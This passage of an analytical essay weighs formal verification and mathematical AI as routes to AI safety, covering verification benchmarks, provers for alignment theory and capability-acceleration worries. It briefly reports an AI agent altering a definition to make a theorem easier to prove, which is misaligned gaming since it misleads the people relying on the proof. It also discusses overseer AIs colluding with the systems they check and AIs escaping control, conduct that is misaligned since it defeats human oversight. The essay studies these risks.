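Finally, a proof may not apply to the system someone is using. If a company sends its customers a proof that its chatbot is harmless, they cannot tell whether it describes the chatbot they are talking to. Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication, supported by secure hardware, to tie a proof to a particular system. This would reduce the amount of physical inspection but not eliminate it, because somebody would still have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

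### From property to reality

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds reaches similar conclusions from experience with ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a testing tool used by about a million developers, and distinguishes four levels: properties, which should always or never be true; the specification, which describes what the system does; the implementation, which is the code that does it; and reality, which is what people care about.

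A hospital pump that delivers a drug must never give a patient an overdose. Its specification might limit delivery to 5 millilitres an hour, with a program controlling the motor. A proof can show that the program meets the specification. But 5 millilitres may be an overdose if a nurse loads a stronger solution, and the motor may stick. An engineer can extend the specification to include drug concentrations, but then needs a sensor that measures them correctly.

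Hatfield-Dodds therefore thinks that a world model and a safety specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality well enough, and would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build formal models, but it does not show that they will be accurate enough to support a guarantee.

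In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds added that monitoring a system for surprises is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, because the guarantee applies only while the model is accurate.

### The one-bit challenge

The talk's first argument is that nobody can usefully reason about the weights of a large model, meaning the numbers it learned in training. Hatfield-Dodds had earlier turned this into a public challenge with a $1,000 prize. The challenge uses an EfficientNet, a common type of image classifier, that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The task is to find the largest possible change in the probability that the network gives to any digit when the last bit of one pixel changes, the smallest change a digital image allows.

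Entrants had to prove their answer before 2023 and could not run the network or do an equivalent computation. They could train their own network or set its weights by hand. Hatfield-Dodds later offered half the prize for any non-trivial bound, and a bet that nobody would succeed by 2025 or prove anything similar about a GPT-3-class model by 2040.

One reader proposed getting around the difficulty by setting the first layers so that rounding turned every pixel value from 0 to 127 into exactly 0 and every value from 128 to 255 into exactly 1. Changing a pixel's last bit never moves it from one range to the other, so the rest of the network would receive the same input and the answer would be zero. Hatfield-Dodds was willing to pay if this worked, but pointed out that it was nothing like a useful safety proof. The trick removes the change in the first layers and gives no method for networks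 whose output the change can affect.

A bound is easy to calculate from the weights, as others thought, but it can be too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can triple a difference, the whole network can multiply it by up to about 3.5 billion. A one-step change in a pixel, 1/255 of the full range, could then change the output by up to 14 million. If the output is a probability, it cannot change by more than 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out.

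### What neural-network verification can do

Researchers have better methods than this, and most of their work concerns a property called local robustness. If $f(x)$ is the label that a network gives to an image $x$, the verifier tries to prove that

$$f(x) = f(x_0) \quad \text{whenever no pixel of } x \text{ differs from } x_0 \text{ by more than } \epsilon.$$

The verifier works out the range of values that each layer can produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows how these ranges become too wide. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the next adds the results to get $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that keeps only the range of each intermediate result (−2 to 2 for both) concludes that the sum lies between −4 and 4.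 Better methods track how the quantities depend on each other, but they quickly fill a graphics processor's memory. Methods that always reach an answer split the problem into cases, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially.

An annual competition shows how far this has come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of questions, up from 16 the year before according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These are some of the networks and the questions about them:

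| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state within set limits; states have 2 to 6 dimensions |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region containing rephrasings of a sentence gets the right class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn the network advises |
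| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

The largest network is big by the standards of safety-critical equipment, but the questions about it concern small changes to particular pictures. The control networks, whose property must hold across the whole state space, are tens of thousands of times smaller. Transformers, the design behind language models, appear only in small versions with two or three layers. The sentence classifier is a small network that takes its input from a language model, which the tools do not verify.

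Developers also lose accuracy when they make models easier to verify. In one case, they trained a small-image classifier so that a verifier could prove its labels would stay the same under pixel changes of up to 8/255. It labelled 57 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier could certify only 35 per cent. Outside the competition, *Veriphi* (2026) describes tests on a 106-million-parameter model that plans Airbus cargo logistics. The verifier confirmed that the model was robust to 5 per cent changes in its inputs on four of ten sampled problems.

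The word "proved" also means less here than it does in Lean. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. The organisers do not yet require proofs that a separate checker could confirm. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for borderline cases where rounding changes the answer, and Hatfield-Dodds had insisted on this point. AI is helping the field, though. The tool in second place was written with Claude Code in two months.

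Language models are much harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{47}$ possible inputs ten pieces long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A verifier that can inspect the model's internals can do better in principle, but only if the set of inputs can be described compactly. *BlockCert* (2025) combines a theorem in Lean with errors measured on test prompts for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and explicitly claims no guarantee for all inputs.

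The two sides therefore hardly disagree about large models. Ammann largely accepts that their weights are intractable, and Omohundro agrees that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. Both want to check what the AI proposes instead. The objection is still a strong one against the older hope of an AGI that provably never lies, unless someone first converts the AGI into ordinary code.

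### Verified tools and the AI that remains

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Conventional programs will not beat machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using general AI systems, and someone will have to make those safe. Restricting AI to harmless tools would not last either, because once a tool can recommend the best next action as commands for a robot, anyone can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop.

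Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning, as long as the surrounding infrastructure rejects anything without a valid proof. This protects only the infrastructure that people have rebuilt this way. Another commenter pointed out to him that an AI could still act through everything else.

The difficulty appears even within software. A programmer in the same discussion, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, explained that one can prove a program does what its owner wants. It is far harder to prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because that would take a model of every server the program might contact. The practical solution is to verify the database, which its owner has to do.

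People cannot be verified, yet Ammann intends Guaranteed Safe AI partly for systems that might manipulate their users. One commenter asked what a sound model of human psychology would look like. Another suggested limiting the AI to messages shorter than some number of bits, on the assumption that messages that short cannot harm a person, but admitted that nobody knows the right number. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite dangerous general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's best answer is that verified infrastructure would leave a hostile AI with fewer ways to do damage. This makes the approach worth having, but it is a weaker claim than saying the approach would keep such an AI under control.

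### What a perfect prover would change

A prover that could instantly settle any formal statement that has a proof or a disproof would remove the technical objection about weights. A network on a real computer has finitely many possible inputs of a given size, so the one-bit question has an exact answer, and the prover would find it even with rounding taken into account. For many other properties, the prover might show that the network does not have them, which would be useful to know but would not make the network safe. Verified software would become cheap to produce wherever a specification exists, and so more competitive with unverified software.

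The other objections would largely remain. People would still have to decide which failures a model includes, measure the starting conditions, define what counts as harm, and confirm that the machine matches its description. They would also still need experiments to test whether the model matches the real world, because a prover can't replace those.

How much this matters depends on how one expects an AI to cause harm. If it has to break into computers, or out of the one it runs on, verified software blocks some of its attacks, so a person can accept all five of Dickson's limitations and still want better provers. Better provers help much less if the AI can persuade people to act for it, or design a pathogen for someone with an unrestricted laboratory.

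## The case that mathematical AI helps safety theory more than it helps capabilities

Some researchers want to use provers to answer theoretical questions about alignment, rather than to verify software. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The questions include which of many possible solutions training finds, when AI agents will collude, and whether two minds that predict the world equally well must share the same concepts. These researchers hope that AI can answer such questions fast enough for theory to catch up with engineering.

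### A gap between mathematics and AI research

Yudhister Kumar set out the argument in May 2026, roughly as follows:

1. By the first quarter of 2027, AI will be nearly superhuman at mathematics. Kumar means that an OpenAI model will prove almost any well-specified statement more efficiently than any human, except perhaps one leading specialist.
2. AI is improving faster at mathematics than at automating AI research.
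3. For a while, therefore, people's ability to verify and understand AI models will grow faster than the ability to build more capable ones.
4. What people gain in that period depends on tools for writing specifications and getting good proofs out of models, and on organisations that can turn money into results.
5. Almost nobody is building the infrastructure to turn more than $100 million of computing into mathematics that matters for safety.
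6. If alignment is easy, today's experimental methods may be enough. If it is hard, guarantees are worth more, and AI has just made them cheaper.

Kumar's first premise has held up well. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported on a link blog that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each (Willison, 2026). The main question in each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The fifth premise is already out of date, because a new nonprofit, Resolution, now has a $160 million grant for partly automated alignment research (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

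The second premise is less secure. Kumar relied on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose median dates were June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. Those dates would leave 15 to 21 months from the end of March 2027. In November 2026 the group shortened its forecasts, and it now thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. Mathematical AI also arrived early, but the period Kumar hoped to use may now last only a few months, and probably not much more than a year.

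A step is also missing between the second premise and the third. The second compares two abilities of AI, whereas the third compares what people understand with how fast capability grows. Capability also grows when companies buy more chips or human researchers have good ideas, whether or not AI can do research. And a theorem adds to understanding only if it concerns the right thing and somebody understands it.

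### Why safety might depend more on theory

Even if AI produces a great deal of theory, that theory could help capabilities as much as safety. In the discussion of Kumar's argument, the main reason given for expecting it to help safety more is that safety has to work the first time. A developer who wants a more capable model can try a hundred changes without understanding any of them, keep the three that raise the score, and lose only the time and money spent on the rest. This doesn't work for a system that could escape human control, because it might be impossible to recover from the first failure. Someone has to know in advance that the method will work, and this takes theory.

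*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey by a mathematician at Cornell, gives an example of what testing can miss. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and it kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin. "Move right" and "get the coin" give identical results on every training level, so no number of tests on such levels could have shown which one the agent had learned.

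Singular learning theory is an attempt to predict which solution training will choose. In its Bayesian version, each solution has a learning coefficient $\lambda$, which is smaller when more of the nearby parameter settings work almost as well. Among solutions that fit $n$ examples equally well, the weight on each is roughly proportional to

$$n^{-\lambda}.$$

With a million examples, a solution with $\lambda = 10$ gets about $10^{12}$ times the weight of one with $\lambda = 12$. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce error, and it is an open problem whether gradient descent favours solutions in the same way. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one.

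This sort of theory could help both safety and capabilities. One reply to Kumar pointed out that a full account of singular learning theory might lead to training methods that reach useful solutions faster. Computational mechanics, another theory used in safety research, might reveal a model's limitations and so help someone build a model without them. There is already a precedent in muP, a theoretically derived set of rules for adjusting training settings as a network gets wider. It lets developers tune a small model, which takes little compute, and transfer the settings to a large one.

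The answer in the discussion was that muP is a rare exception, because theory has contributed little to deep learning in twenty years. That seems a fair reading of the record, but theory was slow and laborious during that time, and developers did without it partly because experiments gave them more for the same effort. If AI makes theory faster and easier, developers may use more of it, so the record is a weaker guide to theory's future contribution than it looks.

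### The earlier two- to three-month window

An undergraduate had predicted such a period before Kumar did. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, published in January 2025, predicted that models able to write near-superhuman proofs in Lean would appear within months. They would still be poor at planning long projects, so for a time the scarce skill would be asking good questions. The post estimated that theorists had two to three months to prepare. It advised them to agree on formal definitions and to each write a list of 100 to 1,000 questions, so as not to waste the first week. It also insisted on formal proofs, because models' informal proofs tended to hide gaps.

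The timetable was wrong by about a year. OpenAI's general reasoning model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad only in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described 2025 as the year AI became useful for many tasks, but the great results came in 2026. One commenter had doubted the deadline from the start, thinking the period could last several years. The models were also better at long projects than the post had assumed, as the verified conversion of zlib to Lean showed.

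The preparation failed because nobody had formalized most of the necessary objects in Lean, including Nash equilibria, probabilistic networks and much of computational complexity. Its author discovered this after spending a few weeks learning Lean, and could not state the questions without those definitions. An effort to write the missing definitions soon grew too large for one student, and the winter break ended.

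AI wrote much of the first draft of Math for AI Safety, a public repository of open problems. Levine describes how Anthropic's model Fable produced about 200 pages of problems in one night in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and those that passed became the repository's starting list. It is still unclear how much solving these problems would help.

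### Concepts before theorems

The main objection, put to Kumar by a commenter called Kaarel, is that there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with the dangers of advanced AI. There are also few whose solutions would excite economists or even physicists. In most fields, most of the work of answering a question is turning it into a well-defined mathematical problem, and nobody has a general method for doing this. Kaarel conceded that a single pivotal problem of this kind would be enough.

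Kumar replied that making proofs easier to produce can help even before a problem is fully specified. A game theorist could calculate equilibria in far more general settings, and a moral philosopher could test what a theory implies. Each answer might show that a definition was wrong, which is how people arrive at better ones. Kumar placed problems on a scale with software at the easy end and properties of minds at the hard end, and admitted that the hard end may be central to solving alignment in full. Kumar thought the best opportunities would lie in between, such as breaking a neural network into circuits that people can understand.

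Other commenters made the same point. One, from the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, thought the bottleneck was the step from concepts to mathematics and favoured having people and AI do philosophy together. Kumar agreed about the philosophy but did not think this step was the whole bottleneck. Another commenter expected AI that could prove almost anything but still not invent good concepts, and suggested we could recognise this if people eventually solved problems on which such an AI had failed. On this view, alignment needs better insight more than guarantees.

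People who do this kind of mathematics mostly side with the critics. In *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal on Manifund, a mathematician concedes that the field is short of good definitions and conjectures rather than proofs, and has no good definition of "safe". The mathematician has also seen an AI agent change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. In the 2026 discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a working mathematician agreed with another participant that many of the problems are ill-defined or too hard. One example is how an agent should reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, because someone has to decide what that question means before anyone can prove a theorem about it.

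There is some evidence that AI is weaker at this part of the work. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports that AI research agents designing algorithms combined known ideas well but struggled to produce new concepts. That was in March, and models have improved a lot since.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has a candidate for Kaarel's missing problem. *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes a precise conjecture from the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that scramble strings of $3n$ bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and a typical circuit should send about $2^n$ of them to outputs that also end in $n$ zeros. If a circuit sends none of them there, then by this idea something must explain it. The conjecture is that one efficient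 checker accepts a short explanation for each such circuit, but accepts no explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits.

A neural network is also a large computation whose behaviour seems to need explaining, and the centre would like to explain it in a similar way. So this well-defined problem matters to an alignment programme. But a proof would only show that explanations exist for these circuits. Researchers would still have to find explanations for real networks, so a slightly weaker form of Kaarel's objection still applies.

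### What AI has proved so far

The best test of Kumar's argument is whether AI has settled any questions in alignment theory. It has, but there are few documented cases, and most come from agent foundations, the study of what agents, goals and beliefs are.

The clearest case concerns natural latents, a theory by John Wentworth and David Lorell about when different minds must share concepts. A latent is a variable that accounts for what two observations have in common, as the temperature of a bath does for two thermometers in it. It is natural if it explains everything the observations $X$ and $Y$ share, and if either observation alone is enough to work it out. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a random variable $V$ roughly meets these conditions, some fixed function $\Gamma$ of the observations does too:

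$$I(X;Y\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X)+H(\Gamma\mid Y)\;\le\; C\,\big[\,I(X;Y\mid V)+I(V;X\mid Y)+I(V;Y\mid X)\,\big]$$

Here $I(X;Y\mid V)$ is the information that $X$ still gives about $Y$ once $V$ is known, and $H(\Gamma\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $\Gamma$ that remains once $X$ is known. Each side is a sum of the errors, and the same constant $C$ must work for every finite pair of observations.

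An earlier claimed proof with $C = 9$ failed when Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw. After about a month of work with frontier models, Lorell (2026) announced a Lean proof with $C = 1771$ in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. Other people, using their own models, lowered the constant to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7. A computer calculation showed that the constant must be greater than 2. Someone who had earlier formalized the conjecture by hand confirmed that the proof also settled that version, which makes it much less likely that the theorem was misstated.

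AI also refuted a stronger conjecture, which required $\Gamma$ to explain the link between $X$ and $Y$ at least as well as $V$ does. In Claude's counterexample, $X$ is a fair coin toss, $Y$ is a copy of $X$ that is wrong one time in ten, and $V$ reveals $X$ one time in a hundred and otherwise reveals nothing. $V$ explains a little of the link, and its other two errors come to about 0.005 bits. A constant $\Gamma$ explains none of the link, so it fails the requirement. For every other $\Gamma$, those two errors come to at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as $V$ reveals $X$ more rarely, so no fixed multiple of $V$'s errors can bound $\Gamma$'s.

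The proof fills a gap in the theory, but it is less clear what anyone has learned from it. Lorell had not studied the original proof closely and described it as unfit for human company. The researchers want a smaller constant mainly because they expect a tighter proof to show why the theorem is true. One contributor, after spending many tokens on the problem, doubted that it was very important to the wider research programme. This is a small example of the step missing from Kumar's argument, because the proof came well before any understanding of why the theorem is true.

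Two more results come from open-source game theory, which studies programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Each program would gain by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most $k$ symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if $k$ is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$. Here $P$ is the statement that both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch had published the version for proofs of limited length, and Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's proof and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

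Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled an open question about what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, and they show that two programs related in this way always make opposite choices when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The human researchers designed the definitions and statements, and Claude agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months.

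This work matters in practice because cooperation between AI systems is dangerous when one is supposed to be checking the other. In experiments with a small library of programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that the programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. This is a reason to limit what AI overseers and the systems they oversee can learn about each other, although programs that search for proofs are very different from language models.

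In all these cases people had already chosen the concepts, and AI was most useful once there was a precise statement to prove, refute or check. Kumar's critics would have predicted this. But Claude's counterexample also supports Kumar's reply, because a researcher quickly learned from it that a definition needed changing. None of these results is directly relevant to how a company should train its next model.

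### Using provers or speeding them up

Resolution, whose founders come from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, is the largest attempt to act on this position. In its launch statement, Resolution argues that theory makes it easier to automate research safely, because a proof or a good theoretical argument helps distinguish real progress from apparent progress. It hopes to prove that a training method would lead to safe behaviour under stated assumptions, then bring real training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove that a neural network is safe. It also concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that automation may not work in time.

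AI can also speed up experimental safety research. Anthropic reports that AI agents devised ways to reduce failures such as deception in models, and that the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Agents can run experiments before anyone has turned a concept into mathematics. But a method that passes every available test can still fail later, and theory would have the advantage in addressing that problem.

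Kumar mainly argues for using provers and assumes that companies will build them. Under the accounting rule, paying alignment theorists to use an existing model can have a large $m_v$ with a small $m_c$. Even this carries some risk. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* reports that the new members worry that research into automation could improve general capabilities and leave less time. Their best guess is that Resolution will avoid such work and focus on making good use of the models it can get.

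By Kumar's argument, a grant to improve provers helps only if it lengthens the time between strong mathematical AI and AI that is strong at AI research. If the grant brings both forward by three months, theorists have as long to use the provers as before, and everyone else working on safety has three months less.

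## The case that mathematical AI is capabilities research

Kumar wanted alignment theorists to use provers that companies were going to build anyway. Some others who worry about AI risk doubt that anyone who shares their worry should help build them. They see a better prover mainly as an advance in general reasoning, whatever its developers intend, and think its uses in safety are too uncertain to make up for that. They have mostly argued this in forum comments, so their case is less developed than the others and needs some reconstruction.

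### The exchange under the AI for Math Fund

In December 2024 Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises donors, and the trading firm XTX Markets announced the AI for Math Fund, which would pay for software, datasets, courses and high-risk research. In *AI for Math Fund announcement*, Constantin (2024) encouraged people working on proof assistants and other verification tools to apply. When the news appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one commenter wrote that it was not clear anyone should want to advance AI for mathematics. Someone replied that such work was critical for Guaranteed Safe AI and for many alignment programmes that do not rely on today's training methods, and asked exactly how it might do harm.

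The critical comments that followed are brief but support one another. Commenters warned that better mathematical AI might improve automated machine-learning research and so bring forward an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs successively better AI. They considered the proposed benefit, Guaranteed Safe AI, too speculative to count for much. Without that benefit, they argued, the fund mostly moves mathematically gifted people into work on AI capabilities. They added that people who do believe in safety guarantees could build the tools for them now and plug in provers whenever those arrive.

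In the accounting rule's terms, the critics think $m_c$ is large, $B$ is small, and $a_v$ is low because the provers will be built anyway.

### From mathematics to automated research

A defender of the fund conceded that mathematical AI would plausibly speed up automated research, but replied that programming ability does so too and matters more. The defender also mentioned a doubt about whether systems built on language models could produce an intelligence explosion, but did not find it convincing. An earlier reply had described mathematics as better than most investments in general capabilities.

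These comparisons help a funder choosing between mathematics and programming, but they are less useful for judging this fund. XTX Markets concentrates its giving on mathematics education and research, so the money it spent on AI might well have gone to mathematics students instead. Compared with funding students, a grant for provers could do harm, even if a grant for coding models would do more harm.

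The comments also leave out how mathematical skill would speed up AI research. *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, an undated essay, argues that AI should become superhuman at pure mathematics before applied subjects because it can practise almost without limit by setting itself problems. The essay predicts that this ability will generalize far, soon making the same systems superhuman at machine learning. They would still have to run experiments, but each would yield more information than a typical human experiment. They would find better network designs and training procedures, and "superhuman everything" would follow soon after.

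How much of this depends on generalization is easy to see from a small calculation. Suppose a share $p$ of the work in AI research is mathematical, and AI does that share $s$ times as fast as before. If everything else takes as long as it did, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-p+p/s}.$$

If the AI speeds up only the mathematics, and that is a tenth of research work ($p$ = 0.1), then even doing it instantly makes research only 11 per cent faster. But if the skill carries over to writing code, designing experiments and choosing what to try, so that $p$ is 0.8, doing that share ten times as fast makes research about 3.6 times as fast. (Both values of $p$ are invented.) A prover that only proves theorems is therefore much less worrying than one whose abilities carry over to other research work.

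*Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, an older forum post, suggested that training on formal proofs might teach neural networks to develop thoughts over time. Networks of the day mostly reacted to whatever was in front of them. Formal proofs record how one precise thought builds on another, so a network that learned to continue them might learn to build on its own thoughts. The post offered no experiment to support this hypothesis. It also discussed the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics, then new, which hoped to make mathematics more legible. The post said this might make the motivations of AI systems more legible too, but it could give no limit on what superhuman mathematical reasoning might achieve, including the pursuit of goals in the real world.

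Someone can accept the mechanism without opposing mathematical AI. According to the essay, one of the best opportunities to influence the future is to prepare for the period when people can direct AI to build a deep understanding of AI systems. Kumar's plan is similar, and the disagreement is about whether to make that period come sooner.

### How speculative the benefit is

The defender replied to the charge of speculation that every new technology is speculative during development, and that engineers already use closely related methods to check real systems. The defender also challenged the critics to name a less speculative plan for dealing with superintelligence, and gave an admittedly uncharitable list of alternatives. The list included hoping that AI will not become much smarter than people, getting everyone to stop forever, and trusting other AI systems to supervise the dangerous ones.

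The point about existing methods has become stronger since 2024, because AI has now verified a good deal of ordinary software. But the critics doubted a plan for controlling superhuman AI, and proofs about encryption libraries are weak evidence that such a plan would work. The list of alternatives doesn't help much either, because even the best available plan can be too unlikely to work to justify speeding up a dangerous technology. One critic made nearly the same argument in a comment, saying that Guaranteed Safe AI may be worth pursuing but does not look promising enough to justify advancing mathematical capabilities for its sake.

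The same doubt came up when Rajarshi, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, proposed paying people to write formal proofs as training data for AI safety. A commenter asked what anyone would use a Lean-proving AI for and which mathematical questions it should answer. The commenter also suspected that the proposal addressed the risks of AI being dumb, when the risks of AI being smart matter more for human survival. Anyone seeking a safety grant for provers should be able to answer these objections, and "verify the software that contains an AI" is a better answer than "make AI safe".

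### Drawing mathematicians into AI

The critics worried that the fund would redirect a lot of talent towards AI capabilities and mostly attract people who favour going ahead at full speed without much reflection. They gave no evidence about who would apply.

The fund's direct effect is probably modest. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the $9.2 million it first committed would pay 23 people for two years. The indirect effects are harder to estimate. The fund also pays for textbooks and courses meant to enlarge the field, and people who learn to train provers have skills that AI companies want. Any company can train models on the open collections of theorems and proofs that the fund supports.

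By 2026 mathematicians had stronger reasons to move to AI companies. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician describes colleagues distressed that amateurs are proving career-defining theorems by asking a chatbot. The poster says some of the best mathematicians, including people who have run leading research groups for decades, are going to OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes" (existential risk, here the risk that AI destroys humanity). The poster thinks persuading many of them not to go would be much easier than recruiting them to alignment research. Private conversations had persuaded about 20 of the poster's acquaintances to put the chance of disaster above 5 per cent, but the conversations seemed to work only because of existing trust.

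If this account is right, grants are now a small part of what draws mathematicians into AI companies. It also suggests that faster provers could move talent in another way, by unsettling the profession sooner and leading some mathematicians to join the companies that built the provers. But mathematicians who join AI companies do not always work on capabilities. The poster mentions Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who left academia to work on safety at OpenAI.

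Commenters also disagreed about what mathematics contributes. One argued that people had so far used it mainly to make AI more capable with little regard for control, which had made the situation worse. Another thought that control depends on a mathematical theory of minds, which would make mathematicians more important than ever. The talent argument is much weaker if the second commenter is right and mathematicians work on that theory.

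### Building the safety tools first

As a practical alternative, the critics proposed creating safety guarantees "into which you can plug in AI capabilities once they arise anyway". A defender replied that this was already the point of the work, and that it required at least some non-trivial advances in AI. The defender recommended reading "the current programme thesis", probably the one ARIA (2024) had published for Safeguarded AI. By then, ARIA had brought forward its call for work on applications so that real users' needs could shape the rest of the programme.

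Engineers can write specifications, build models of a power grid and improve proof checkers without any AI. But to find out whether their tools work on systems of realistic size, they need large proofs, which people could write only slowly by hand. In 2024 a lack of capable provers was a real obstacle to testing such tools. It is much less of one now that general models can write long proofs, so the advice to work on the tools and leave the provers to others is better for a funder today than it was then.

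One critical commenter suspected that the fund might not matter, except by slightly hastening something that Google DeepMind would finish anyway. If so, the grants would do little good or harm, which weakens the case that they are harmful. But the fund asks for projects that are unlikely to happen under business as usual, and critics should take it more seriously the better it is at finding them.

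### The same dispute in 2022

LessWrong users had discussed much of this before. On 2 February 2022, OpenAI announced a prover for Lean, a 774-million-parameter language model trained by expert iteration that had solved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (Bailey 2022, *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*). Several commenters on *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* were unimpressed because one of the two proofs was a single line that relied mostly on an existing Lean tactic.

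One commenter nevertheless called this kind of research "very harmful" and asked OpenAI to stop. When someone suggested the milder "harmful in expectation", the commenter compared the work to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Such research risks a pandemic and weakens the norm that scientists should refuse to take huge risks for small gains. The accounting rule omits damage to this norm, but on the commenter's view, even a prover that brings no capabilities forward does harm by making reckless research more normal. The person who suggested the milder wording agreed about the danger but thought condemnation would win over fewer researchers.

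Others found it strange to single out mathematics, which they considered some of the best capabilities research for alignment. They referred to proposals for AI that learns science and mathematics but little about people, and so is less able to manipulate them. One of them hoped that mathematical AI would produce the theory needed to solve alignment before the AI became general. That looks much less plausible now that the strongest provers are general models.

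A sceptic answered with the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches statements with types of program and proofs with programs. For instance, a suitable proof that every list can be sorted is also a program that sorts lists. The sceptic concluded that the distance between solving mathematical problems and writing AI is, strictly speaking, zero. That conclusion is too strong, because the correspondence shows only that proofs and programs can share a form. Whether a new training method works depends on data and experiments, and no theorem shows that a good prover will be good at working with them.

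At the time of the discussion, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in late 2032, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 below 8 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

### What the builders say they are building

People who build and fund mathematical AI say it is meant to improve general reasoning, which is what critics fear. Tom Kalil, who heads Renaissance Philanthropy, said at the fund's launch that combining AI with mathematics could advance fundamental mathematics, "the reasoning capability of AI systems" and the writing of verifiable code. UCSC's *Open Call* (2024), which passed the fund's invitation on to scientists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, described its purpose as accelerating automated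 theorem proving and its use in mathematics.

After the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI's Alexander Wei told Scientific American that the team wanted methods that work beyond mathematics, and that mathematics is a good proving ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct. His colleague Hsu added that OpenAI's goal is to build AGI, and that everything the team did for the olympiad had to be useful for that. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei as saying that the result came "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". The roundup *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes this as the most impressive thing about the result.

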